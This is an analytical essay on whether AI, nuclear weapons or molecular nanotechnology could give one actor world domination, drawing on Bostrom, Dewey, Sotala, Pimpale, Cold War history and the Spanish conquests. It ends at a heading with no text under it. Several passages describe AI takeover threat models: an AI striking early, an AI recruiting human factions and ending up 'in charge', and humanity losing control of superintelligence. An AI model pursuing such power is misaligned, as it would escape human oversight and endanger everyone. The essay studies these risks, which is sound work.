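# Routes to decisive strategic advantage through AI and other technologies

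## What is a decisive strategic advantage, and by what routes might it be won?

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead over everyone else large enough for one actor to take control of the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the phrase in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he defined it as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". The actor could be a state, a company, a small group of people or an AI system. Most writing on the subject is about AI, but the definition doesn't require it. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) had already named two technologies that might produce such a lead, AI and molecular nanotechnology (the hoped-for ability to manufacture things molecule by molecule).

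Many arguments about AI policy now rely on the idea of a decisive strategic advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in a widely read 2024 essay that states with superintelligent AI would completely dominate states without it. In the same year, a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to get to advanced AI first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that a race must be something a country can win. Nobody talks of a "GDP race", because no level of GDP counts as having won. World domination would count, which is why the case for racing depends so heavily on it, but they doubt that the first country to reach AGI would achieve it. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, also think it far from clear that such an advantage is technically possible, but they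 add that a rival who fears one might start a war to prevent it, even if nobody could ever achieve it.

### Having the advantage and using it

Bostrom calls the end state a singleton, meaning a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and it controls the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine that hardly anyone notices in daily life, or even a universally adopted moral code that enforces itself.

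A decisive strategic advantage is one way of getting to a singleton. In *Superintelligence 7*, a summary of Bostrom's chapter for an online reading group, Katja Grace (2014) separates two questions: whether any project will gain the advantage, and whether it will then use it to form a singleton. A project could well choose not to. The leaders of a state might be put off by the deaths or the chance of failure, or they might disagree among themselves. As Grace summarises him, Bostrom thinks a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to go through with it. A singleton could also form without anyone being far ahead. Bostrom mentions gradual agreement, perhaps after a catastrophe, and notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations both came out of world wars.

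### Some terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the cognitive work humans can do. Some writers set the standard higher; Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, for example, require AGI to match the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive domains.

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* calls it fast if it takes hours to weeks and slow if it takes months to years. Diffusion is the spread of a technology from its first developer to others, who may copy, steal, buy or independently discover it.

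Second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack, protects even the weaker side in a conflict. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives the example of a United States that expects to win an all-out war with China but will not risk losing a major city.

### How high is the bar?

Other writers have set the threshold higher or lower than Bostrom does, so people who disagree about whether AI could confer "decisive" power sometimes disagree only about what the word means.

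The AI risk researcher Kaj Sotala sets the lowest threshold. His *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* defines a *major* strategic advantage as one sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, where a catastrophe means serious damage on a global scale and ten million or more deaths. The threshold is this low because an AI system might attack well before it could take over the world. Suppose two AI systems could each take over the world given enough time to prepare. Each risks the other moving first, so each may do best to act early, even with a poor chance of success. A failed attempt could still kill hundreds of millions of people.

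Destroying the world takes much less than dominating it. A state might build a device that could kill everyone, including its own leaders. The device would easily meet Sotala's threshold but not Bostrom's, because using it would leave no one to rule or be ruled. Threatening to use it works only to the extent that others believe the leaders would choose to die, and a rival can respond by building its own. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry likewise says that domination may be a much higher bar than the threat of destruction, and may require that no existing or future attack could dislodge the dominant party.

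Katzke and Futerman work with a "decisive military advantage", which concerns armed force alone. They set two conditions for superintelligence to provide one. First, military capability must increase extremely rapidly or discontinuously, because if the gains were gradual, other states would keep rough parity through their own projects, or would see what was coming and interfere. Second, the new capability must undermine existing deterrents, especially nuclear ones. An actor could meet both conditions and still be unable to govern the countries it defeated. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that even AI-designed "wonder-weapons" would leave in place several of the constraints that keep powerful states from turning military capability into the political outcomes they want.

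Patell and Guest use the strictest definition of decisive strategic advantage, which they take from forthcoming work by Coates. The holder must be able to get its preferred outcomes "across all levers of power" and to keep that position indefinitely. Coates concludes that even an actor that alone possessed powerful AI would be unlikely to meet this standard.

Pimpale proposes a definition that is easier to check. An actor has the advantage if it can unilaterally halt everyone else's development of technology stronger than its own while continuing its own development, and plausibly has the political will to do so. Pimpale argues that such an actor will eventually dominate the world, even if it governs no one at first. The doomsday device fails this test as well, because it would stop its owner's research along with everyone else's. An enforceable treaty might pass. If a group of countries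 ran a single joint AI project and punished any country that defected, Pimpale would say that their collective leadership had gained the advantage without fighting a war.

The part of the test about ability improves on "complete world domination", because one can ask whether a given weapon would shut down the other side's laboratories. The part about will is more awkward. Pimpale's example is a pathogen that kills 99% of humanity and spares a chosen few who are immune. A terrorist group might use it and a democracy would not, so it is a decisive advantage only for the terrorist group. Including will is sensible for forecasting what will happen, but it means that an election could create or abolish a decisive advantage with no change in any arsenal. For judging what a technology makes possible, it seems better to keep Bostrom's separation between the power and the decision to use it.

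### Who accepts the premise

One of experts' main disagreements about AI's future is whether it could meet the higher thresholds. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts published statements by researchers, company leaders and others into three camps.

The dominance doctrine holds that the first actor to develop superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage through two mechanisms working together. AI automates AI research, so a small initial lead speeds up further progress and grows. AI also designs and operates new weapons, until the leader can neutralise every opponent's defences cheaply and at little risk. This argument assumes that the developers can control the superintelligence.

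The extinction doctrine drops that assumption. Its adherents largely agree about how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will become, but they expect humanity to lose control of it, which would likely lead to extinction or permanent disempowerment. In effect, they accept that superintelligence would bring decisive power but don't think its makers would hold that power.

Adherents of the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over some or most of the tasks people do now, and to do them faster and more cheaply, but not to produce military technology that lets one actor prevail over all others. They disagree about much else, including whether the result will be good.

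The boundaries are loose, as Amadori and colleagues admit, and many experts hedge between camps. The classification also covers only AI, so someone could consistently hold the replacement view and still believe that some other invention might one day let a single state dominate the world. Someone who fears extinction has a particular reason to ask whether anyone could get control of the situation without building a superintelligence.

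### Ways to end the danger from AI

That last question has its own literature, which grew out of worries about safety rather than power. Dewey (2015) argues in *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff* that if every AI project carries some risk of catastrophe, humanity's chance of survival decays exponentially for as long as new projects keep starting. With an independent risk *p* per project, the chance of getting through *n* projects is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An illustrative risk of 1% per project leaves about a 37% chance of surviving a hundred projects and about 5% of surviving three hundred. The chance of survival can level off if safety methods improve quickly enough to shrink *p*, but Dewey worries that many projects will be unable or unwilling to invest in robust safety. One safe AI does not solve this problem, because something still has to stop the unsafe ones or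 make them safe.

Dewey finds four classes of strategy that could plausibly end the period of risk:

- international coordination;
- a sovereign AI, meaning a superintelligence that acts independently on a global scale;
- an AI-empowered project, in which people use the capabilities of a powerful AI to end the danger;
- some other decisive technological advantage.

*Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) covers similar ground but sorts solutions by how many AI systems the world ends up with. The "no AI" class includes bans, slowdowns and physically destroying the means to build AI. In the "one AI" class, the first powerful system prevents others from arising, whether a single actor seizes power with it or many countries build it together. The other two classes are a network of many AIs that police one another, and humans who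 merge with AI or work inside it. Safety in the network depends on a balance in which no rogue AI can take over the world, so this approach amounts to a plan for preventing anyone from gaining a decisive advantage.

Laid side by side, the two schemes do not line up neatly:

| Dewey's class | Where it falls for Turchin and colleagues | Does one actor gain a decisive advantage? |
|---|---|---|
| International coordination | "No AI" if states agree on a ban, "one AI" if they build a system jointly | Only if the coalition counts as one actor |
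| Sovereign AI | "One AI" | Yes, the AI itself |
| AI-empowered project | "One AI" | Yes, whoever runs the project |
| Other decisive technological advantage | No class of its own; closest to the destructive options under "no AI" | Yes, whoever holds the technology |

The bottom row is unusual. Turchin and colleagues consider a nuclear power acting alone to destroy AI research centres, electronics and power supplies around the world, including its own. They reject the idea as immoral and impractical, and they expect it would work only temporarily, since an industrial civilisation that recovered could build AI again. It also fails Pimpale's test, because the attacker would wreck its own technology. A technology in Dewey's fourth class would have to be more selective.

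### Three routes

If one sets aside international coordination, in which no single actor pulls ahead, three routes to a decisive strategic advantage remain.

The first route is advanced AI. Someone builds AGI or superintelligence, which brings dominance through new weapons, better strategy, or economic growth that rivals cannot match. This route includes Dewey's sovereign AI, as well as an AI-empowered project if the AI is powerful enough.

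The second route is limited AI. The actor keeps the system narrow, or keeps it from improving itself, and uses it to win or enforce control without building a superintelligence. Turchin and colleagues list one version in which narrow AI adds to a nuclear power's existing advantage, improves its ability to strike first, and unifies the world before superintelligence arrives. The "AI nanny" and the "pivotal act", two proposals for stopping dangerous AI projects everywhere, at least partly follow this route.

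The third is a technology that people could in principle develop without advanced AI. Bostrom's nanotechnology is the standard example.

The routes overlap. Advanced and limited AI are hard to separate because nobody knows how much intelligence a takeover needs. Sotala considers an AI with only the abilities required to take over the world, looking mainly at social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. A system could be superhuman at one of these but mediocre at mathematics, and so not count as a superintelligence. The level required also depends on everyone else's defences, so a given skill at making pathogens is more dangerous in a world poorly protected against them. A developer might therefore build a system capable of winning a decisive advantage while regarding it as a limited tool.

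The line between AI and other technologies is even harder to draw, because AI may invent the other technologies. Pimpale's list of candidate pathways includes disarming nuclear strikes, drone swarms, chemical and biological weapons, cyberweapons, industrial capture and nanotechnology. Human engineers could work on all of these, and have worked on most of them. Pimpale also expects an early superintelligence to reach technologies that people already foresee, and that would otherwise arrive in 20 to 50 years, before it reaches anything unimaginable. He expects an actor bent on domination to take the first workable option rather than wait for a better one. If that is right, the first and third routes could end in the same weapon. They would differ in how quickly the weapon arrived, and therefore in how much time rivals had to copy it or prepare for it.

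### Five questions to put to each route

1. *How large a lead does it need?* On Grace's summary, a project gains the advantage when the gap between its capability and everyone else's is big enough, and in the historical examples Bostrom looked at, leading projects were ahead by a few months to a few years. Whether that is enough depends largely on takeoff. In a fast one, Pimpale argues, the leader could reach technologies that were otherwise decades or centuries off before anyone else had started. In a slow one several projects climb together. Diffusion pulls the other way. In a reply published with Grace's summary, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objects that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, or at least through a country or a wartime coalition, so anyone who predicts a decisive lead from AI has to explain why AI is unusual. The same demand applies to nanotechnology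 or anything else.

2. *Which material inputs does it need?* Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium or plutonium, biological weapons need a laboratory, and cyberweapons need only a computer, as Pimpale notes. The inputs decide who can take the route at all, and what other countries could detect or withhold. Turchin and colleagues counted around 200 chip factories in the world in 2019, each costing billions of dollars, which makes advanced chips easier to watch than code. Inputs also limit what intelligence can do by itself, since a new weapon may need large amounts of energy and slow physical experiments however clever its designer is.

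3. *How long does it take?* Pimpale frames this as breakout time: how long an actor would have to control the AI before its position became unbeatable. If the answer is a few hours, a rogue employee is a threat. If it is a few days, a military coup might be enough. If it is years, the actor has to hold on to the technology in full view of rivals who have every reason to interfere.

4. *Does it survive retaliation?* The attacker does not need to reduce the damage from a counterattack to zero. Patell and Guest put the requirement as bringing the expected harm below what the attacker would find unacceptable, which still demands a lot against a large nuclear arsenal. Pimpale lists the ways deterrence can fail: the victim's leaders are dead or unwilling to strike back, their weapons no longer work, or the attacker has shelters and missile defences, or does not care about its own losses. A route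 that achieves none of these leaves the attacker deterred, much as nuclear powers are now.

5. *Does it last?* Any advantage is relative to its time. The EA Forum entry observes that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today. Patell and Guest think a rival might reasonably expect an American lead to be temporary, either because the rival would catch up in AI or because it would find some other strategic advantage. Bostrom's answer is that the leader could use its superiority to stop others catching up, and that a singleton, once formed, might be permanently stable if surveillance and other security technologies were good enough. But somebody has to form it first, and an actor whose lead will run out in two years has two years in which to decide whether to try.

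## Has any earlier technology given one country such an advantage?

The United States was in something like that position from 1945 to 1949, when no other country had nuclear weapons. Those four years are the best historical test available. Only the United States could destroy a city with a single bomb, and its leaders knew that a hostile rival would eventually catch up, but it did not take over the world. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom thinks the United States may have had a decisive military advantage during the monopoly and for some time afterwards, or could at least have built one. Which of these is true depends first on how many bombs it had.

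### The arsenal

The US government kept the size of its early stockpile secret for more than thirty years. It declassified the totals for 1945 to 1948 in the early 1980s and released the full series up to 1961 in December 1993. The official figures below come from the U.S. Department of Energy's *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions 1946 to the Present*. Some sources, such as Gartner's table *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, give higher figures. The official series is safer to use because each year's total matches the department's own record of bombs built and retired.

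| Year | Bombs (official) | Built that year | Combined yield, megatons | Bombs (Gartner) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 7 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 4 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 43 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 123 | 4.19 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 264 | 9.53 | 369 |

By either count, the United States had very few bombs for most of its nuclear monopoly. Its stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024).

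In the spring of 1947 the United States probably had parts for about seven atomic bombs, none of them fully assembled. Each weighed about five tons and took a team of specialists roughly two days to put together. Through 1948 only about thirty B-29 bombers could carry one, all of them in a single group based in New Mexico. A B-29 could not fly from there to the Soviet Union and back, so an attack depended on airfields much closer to the target. More than 260 aircraft could deliver atomic bombs by June 1950, but the American monopoly had already ended.

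The American nuclear monopoly ended on 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in Kazakhstan. Stalin had ordered an all-out programme two weeks after Hiroshima, and spies helped speed it up. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, passed on the design of the Nagasaki bomb, and Soviet engineers copied it closely. The test shocked officials in Washington, where intelligence agencies had thought 1953 the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb.

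### What planners thought an attack would achieve

American officers planned how to fight and win a nuclear war with the Soviet Union. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) follows these plans through several versions. In Pincher, drafted in 1946, bombers would attack Soviet industry from bases in Britain, Egypt and India while the navy secured the sea lanes and the country mobilised for an invasion, which the planners hoped the atomic offensive might make unnecessary. Broiler, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff approved in November 1947, kept the air offensive but assumed much smaller forces. In 1948, the planners who drafted Crankshaft briefly considered bombing the population to break its will, but decided against it because they did not understand how killing civilians would do that.

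All these plans had to deal with a Soviet army that was far larger than the American, British and French forces facing it and could overrun much of Western Europe. By 1948 the best the planners could offer was a fighting retreat and an attempt to hold the Rhine.

The most careful estimate of what an atomic attack on the Soviet Union would do came in May 1949, three months before the first Soviet atomic test. A committee of officers under the air force general Hubert Harmon assessed the current war plan, Trojan, for the Joint Chiefs. The plan called for atomic attacks on 70 urban areas in about 30 days. *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* concluded that the attack would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, though not permanently. Oil refining would suffer most, and aviation fuel would soon run short. As many as 2.7 million people would die, and there would be another 4 million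 casualties.

The committee thought that the attack would not bring about surrender or seriously weaken the leadership's hold on the country, and that it would make most Soviet citizens more willing to fight. It also thought Soviet forces could still advance quickly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, and would weaken only later, as fuel and equipment ran down. For comparison, the Soviet Union had lost around 27 million people in the war against Germany. A commenter in Grace's reading group on Bostrom's book similarly points out that the country recovered after losing a great deal of territory and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942.

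Even this was an optimistic case, because the committee was instructed to assume that every bomb would reach its target. The Joint Chiefs had ordered a separate study of how many bombers would get through. They also regarded the conclusions about Soviet morale as informed opinion on a question nobody could settle. Harmon and colleagues called the bomb the only means of doing serious damage quickly, and wanted the air force ready to use it early in any war. But they described it as a very useful weapon in a long conventional war, which would have to be won with armies as well.

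### The argument for striking first

Several well-known people thought that the United States should use its nuclear monopoly before it ended. Bertrand Russell, who had long been active in anti-war movements, favoured threatening or launching a first strike, as did the mathematician John von Neumann. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a study held by the Pentagon, also names Winston Churchill and gives the reasoning that if the democracies should have attacked Hitler's Germany before it grew strong, they should do the same to Stalin's Soviet Union.

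Preventive nuclear war had more support inside the government than official policy suggested. Gentile names several senior officers who argued for it. Admiral Ralph Ofstie recommended it in a classified memo. General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College from 1947, taught that an enemy commits an act of war by building a force meant to destroy you, so striking first counts as defence. In December 1947 the board that evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini, led by the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reached a similar conclusion. The Joint Chiefs agreed that Truman should consider it and put brackets around the relevant paragraphs so that he would notice them.

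Truman never adopted the policy. In his memoirs he wrote that "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Memoirs are weak evidence of what a president thought at the time, and Gentile believes that Truman later attributed the logic of deterrence to years when his officers were thinking about how to win. The administration's actions in 1950 are better evidence. In August, Francis Matthews, the Secretary of the Navy, said in a speech that the country should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace", and the government disowned his remarks. When Anderson publicly recommended a preventive war soon afterwards, the air force's chief of staff removed him from his post.

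Both men spoke out a year after the monopoly ended. The historian Marc Trachtenberg has described how American officials in the early 1950s came to see their nuclear lead as a "wasting asset", worth less each year as the Soviet Union built up its own forces. The loss of the monopoly made war look more likely to some of them. According to the chapter *NSC-68* in the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, Paul Nitze, the State Department official in charge of drafting a new national strategy in early 1950, thought the danger was considerably greater than it had been the previous autumn. His team nonetheless rejected a deliberate attack because they thought that most Americans would find it unacceptable and that a nuclear strike alone would probably not make Moscow give in.

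### The Baruch Plan

The United States also tried to turn its monopoly into a permanent settlement by negotiation. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. An international agency would control uranium and thorium mining and all dangerous nuclear technology, and inspect every country for violations. The permanent members of the Security Council would give up their vetoes on nuclear matters, so that none of them could block its own punishment. Once the system was working, the United States would hand over its bombs.

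The order of these steps was a large part of the problem. The Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and stop its own programme while the United States still had the world's only atomic bombs. Moscow proposed banning the bomb and destroying existing weapons first, with controls to follow, which would have left the Americans relying on Soviet promises. The veto mattered too, because Stalin could see that without it the United States and its friends would easily outvote him. When the UN's atomic energy commission voted on the plan in December 1946, the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and without Soviet agreement the plan was never carried out.

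If the plan had worked, it would have created something close to Bostrom's singleton, at least in nuclear matters, without a war. Bostrom thinks this might have required fairly little sacrifice. But the monopoly gave the United States little bargaining power, because Stalin was already building a bomb and had no strong reason to fear the nine the Americans had.

### Why the monopoly went unused

Until 1948, a shortage of bombs is almost enough by itself to explain why the United States did not use its nuclear monopoly to dominate the world. Another participant in Grace's reading group suggests that it could have done so by dropping its first few bombs on Soviet cities and quickly building more. But the country built only seven bombs in 1946 and four in 1947, so it could not have replaced them quickly. If scarcity is the reason, the monopoly was not decisive in those years, although a government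 that wanted to conquer the world would presumably have built bombs faster.

*Moral and political restraint.* The best evidence for restraint comes from after 1949, when a shortage of bombs no longer explains much of why the United States did not strike. By 1953 it had 1,169 warheads. In 1950 the Soviet Union could have struck American territory only by sending bombers on one-way missions or by smuggling bombs into harbours. If a first strike could ever have won, it was probably in the early 1950s, but the United States did not launch one. If restraint is the explanation, the United States may have had the power to win without the will to use it, so its inaction is a poor guide to what a less scrupulous government would have done.

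*Uncertainty about the rival.* American intelligence expected the Soviet bomb about four years later than it arrived, and nobody knew how Soviet citizens would react to an attack. Such uncertainty can waste an advantage, because a government that expects its monopoly to last until 1953 has little reason to hurry in 1948. The record supports uncertainty as a contributing cause of American restraint, but better information would not obviously have led to war, since the best guess of the officers on Harmon's committee about Soviet behaviour was discouraging.

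*The difficulty of occupation.* World domination requires somebody to govern the defeated country, or at least to keep it from rearming. Pincher's planners expected to need an invasion, and the United States had sent most of its wartime army home. Bostrom describes a less demanding option, which is to threaten to bomb the industry behind any new nuclear programme and to carry out the threat if necessary. That might have met Pimpale's test, which requires only that an actor be able to stop everyone else's development. The United States would still have had to know where the Soviet facilities were and bomb them again whenever they were rebuilt, while the Soviet army was in Western Europe.

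A shortage of bombs and the strength of the Soviet army seem to have limited the United States most during its nuclear monopoly, and restraint mattered most afterwards. So the United States probably never had a decisive strategic advantage between 1945 and 1949, though it had a chance to build one. This case is weaker evidence about a weapon that could disarm every other country at the press of a button without hurting anyone. Bostrom imagines a country with such a weapon and thinks its leaders would find a first strike much more tempting than Truman did.

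### How long leads have lasted

The Soviet Union took 49 months to catch up with the United States on the atomic bomb. Bostrom compares this with five other races between the superpowers and gives the approximate gap between the leader and its nearest follower in each. The last column, also from his data, shows when a third country reached the same milestone.

| Technology | Leader | Follower | Gap in months | Third country |
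|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | US, 1945 | USSR, 1949 | 49 | UK, 1952 |
| Fusion bomb | US, 1952 | USSR, 1953 | 36 | UK, 1957 |
| Satellite launch | USSR, 1957 | US, 1958 | 4 | France, 1965 |
| Human spaceflight | USSR, 1961 | US, 1961 | 1 | China, 2003 |
| Intercontinental missile | US, 1959 | USSR, 1960 | 4 | UK, 1968 |
| Multiple-warhead missile | US, 1970 | USSR, 1975 | 60 | UK, 1979 |

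The fusion bomb's 36-month gap does not match its dates because the 1953 date is for a Soviet device that was only partly a fusion weapon. The gap is measured to the first true Soviet hydrogen bomb, in 1955.

The median gap is 20 months, and none of the six leads led to domination, including the five-year lead in multiple warheads. The sample is small, and all six cases involve the same two countries, which spied on each other and spent enormous sums to keep up. Countries without those resources took much longer to catch up. Leads were also far longer in the distant past, when techniques spread slowly. China kept the secret of silk for more than two thousand years, by Bostrom's account. It made a great deal of money from silk but did not gain control over the countries that bought it.

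The length of a lead in months is a poor measure of advantage unless we also know what the leader can do in that time. In its 49 months as the only nuclear power, the United States went from 2 bombs to 170. A country that could have gone from 2 to 10,000 in the same period would have faced a very different choice.

### The Industrial Revolution

Britain's lead in industry lasted for decades. It began to mechanise in the late eighteenth century, and it tried to keep its methods to itself by forbidding skilled workers to emigrate until 1824 and restricting exports of machinery until 1843. Belgium, France, Germany and the United States industrialised anyway, and by the early twentieth century Germany and the United States made more steel than Britain. Industrial states conquered much of Africa and Asia, so the technology gave them enormous power over people who lacked it, but there were several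 such states and they kept one another in check.

Many later technologies spread with even less effect on which countries were powerful. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* gives the example of electricity, which made Thomas Edison rich but left the balance of power about where it was. Every developed country now has it.

Paul Christiano expects the arrival of advanced AI to resemble the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, an essay by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, accepts this comparison and puts the chance that one project could gain a decisive advantage at 30% or more, although people often take the comparison to mean that nobody will get far enough ahead to dominate. If progress ran ten times faster, a lead of 49 months would be worth about 41 years of industrial-era progress,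 and at a hundred times faster it would be worth about 400. An army from 1900 would have easily defeated one from 1860. The main uncertainty is whether copying would speed up as much as invention. If it did, a lead that once lasted forty years would shrink to four years at ten times the speed, or a few months at a hundred times, and the leader would be no further ahead than Britain was in the Industrial Revolution. Bostrom suspects that lags cannot shrink indefinitely, because even a rival that watches the leader closely needs months to change its approach.

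### The Spanish conquests

The strongest candidates for a decisive advantage come from the sixteenth century. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with a few hundred men, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with fewer than two hundred men. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, treats these conquests as evidence that someone could take over the world without first being more powerful than everyone else combined. He also cites Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized key trading ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Kokotajlo warns that he is not a historian and that a few cases prove nothing about AI.

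Disease is the most serious objection. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520, before the final siege, and killed the emperor and many of the army's commanders. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed the previous emperor and so set off a civil war that was just ending when Pizarro arrived. The Spanish did not plan these epidemics, which had nothing to do with better weapons. After critics pressed the point, Kokotajlo added a caveat that such takeovers may need a society already in disarray, though he thinks disarray is common enough that this weakens his case only a little. He had read more of the history by the time he gave his talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, and his overall opinion had not changed. The Portuguese example supports his case because people around the Indian Ocean already lived with the same diseases as Europeans. But Albuquerque took ports, and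 Portugal never controlled the large states inland.

Historians such as Matthew Restall also object that "a few hundred men" leaves out most of the army. Local peoples who wanted to be rid of the Aztecs, above all the Tlaxcalans, did much of the fighting, and Kokotajlo himself puts the native share of Cortés's army at 98%. He replied in Grace's reading group that an AI would recruit allies too. Its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them and somehow in charge at the end. That is a fair reply if the question is whether a small outsider can win. It does less to show that technology was decisive, because the Spanish benefited from an epidemic, a civil war and thousands of allies as well as steel and horses.

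The conquests were also regional. Spain dominated Mexico and Peru but still had to contend with France and the Ottoman Empire, which had guns and ships of their own. The Aztecs and Incas had neither, and they had little time to catch up. Within a few years of Pizarro's arrival, Inca rebels were using captured horses and Spanish weapons, but by then more Spaniards were arriving by sea, and the last independent Inca state fell in 1572.

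## Could a technology other than AI still give one actor decisive advantage?

The United States added only four atomic bombs to its arsenal in 1947, and this slow production is a large part of why its nuclear monopoly achieved so little. Molecular nanotechnology, the non-AI technology that people most often name as a future source of world domination, would remove this limit because its factories could build more factories.

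### Molecular manufacturing

Ordinary manufacturing shapes matter in bulk, moving billions of atoms at a time. Molecular manufacturing would position individual molecules to build products with almost every atom where the designer wanted it. The engineer Eric Drexler popularized the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and called the machine that would do this an assembler. Ribosomes in living cells already do something similar when they make proteins by joining amino acids in the order specified by genetic instructions. Drexler proposed a general-purpose version that could work with much stronger materials and, given the right instructions, build another assembler.

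The idea is militarily important because assemblers could copy themselves. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) quotes a calculation by Drexler in which an assembler takes 1,000 seconds, about 17 minutes, to make a copy. Because each copy also makes copies, the population would double 36 times in ten hours, passing 68 billion. In less than a day, the assemblers would together weigh a ton.

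Suppose two rivals have equally good machines that double in number every *T* hours, and one rival starts *L* hours earlier. While both keep growing, the first has 2^(*L*/*T*) times as many machines. At Drexler's speed, an hour's head start gives it 12 times as many. The design in *Architectural Considerations*, a technical paper on self-copying systems, is a hundred times slower. It takes 28 hours to copy itself and needs 60 generations, or 69 days, before there are enough machines to make objects of everyday size. Even at that speed, a week's head start gives the first rival about 66 times as many machines, and a month's gives it about 60 million times as many.

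Those ratios cannot last, because the machines run out of raw material or energy. The leader stops growing when it reaches that limit, and a rival on the same growth curve reaches it *L* hours later. So a country that is a week ahead is enormously stronger for about a week.

Drexler concluded that the first state to get assemblers could build a decisive military force with unprecedented speed. Its engineers could design weapons on computers beforehand and start production as soon as the first assembler worked. Much would therefore depend on the "leading force", his term for whoever was ahead at the time. Drexler wanted democracies to lead and to use their position to build defences rather than an empire. *Policy and Prospects*, a chapter of a later book he co-wrote, describes a scenario in which Japan, Europe and the United States race one another and their strategists play nanotechnology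 war games and "come away shaken".

### What if two countries get it together?

In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, the physicist Mark Gubrud (1997) thought that near-equal rivals were the more likely case and the more dangerous one. Whereas nuclear weapons make rivals cautious because neither can escape retaliation, self-copying factories would make them hurry. Each generation of copying by which a country fell behind would roughly double its rival's advantage in weapons, and an imbalance of a few to one might be enough for a successful first strike, so neither side could safely wait to see whether the other had started.

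Gubrud expects the danger to continue after both sides have run out of material. By then, their weapons would fill the oceans and the space around the Earth, each within close range of an enemy. An attacker who struck everywhere at once would have the advantage, because the victim's order to fire back cannot travel faster than light. The more weapons there were, the closer together they would be and the less time the victim would have to respond.

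Gubrud thinks a country with a big enough lead might even be able to disarm a nuclear power by infiltrating it with insect-sized sabotage devices and mass-producing interceptors and shelters. The lagging country could respond by building more warheads and hiding them better, and nanomachines might be especially vulnerable to radiation.

But Gubrud doubts that any country will get so far ahead. He argues that the cost of being early rises steeply, so even a huge programme would buy a lead of a few years at most, and that elected leaders would probably lack the nerve to attack a large nuclear arsenal. The cost argument is weak on his own figures, because if a full build-up can take as little as a day, a lead of a few years is far more than enough. It holds only if the first assemblers are slow and depend on special vats and feedstocks, which Gubrud thinks likely, since rivals could then catch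 up while the leader was still improving its machines. The American record after 1945 gives some support to his claim about leaders' nerve, though it is the record of only one democracy.

### "Total nano domination"

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over the same question in November 2008, in an online exchange later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Yudkowsky asked why no country had ever used a lead in computing to take over the world, even though engineers use computers to design better computers. He answered that a firm with better software still bought its chips from Intel and its electricity from the power company, as did its competitors. It could not improve those inputs itself, or keep the benefit to itself when somebody else improved them. An assembler that could make solar cells and take its materials from the environment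 would need few suppliers. Its owner could improve every stage of production and keep all the gains, which would compound.

Hanson replied with extracts from his essay *Dreams of Autarky* (1999), which argues that futurists expect far too much autarky, or self-sufficiency. His examples include stories in which one group suddenly takes over through nanotechnology, AI or space colonisation. He argues that the modern world became rich through specialists who work near one another and trade with everyone else, and that people underestimate this because human minds evolved in small tribes that made nearly everything they used. A few days later, in *Whither Manufacturing?*, he added that nanotechnology gives no general reason to expect production to become local. Where people make things depends on the balance between the savings and the costs of scale.

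Hanson's argument is about efficiency, which a government preparing for war may not care about. A self-contained factory that wastes nine-tenths of its energy would still be a formidable weapon if it doubled every day. His argument is stronger against early machines, which would need purified chemicals, precision parts and skilled people from many firms in several countries. Yudkowsky concedes part of this, calling self-replication a very advanced capability and saying that people wrongly think it is easy because every living cell has it.

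Hanson also worried that if each side in a technology race thinks the winner takes everything, each has a reason to treat the race as a total war, whether or not the technology would have been decisive. He and Gubrud disagree about how production will work, but both expect much of the damage to come from fear of a rival's lead.

### Can anyone build an assembler?

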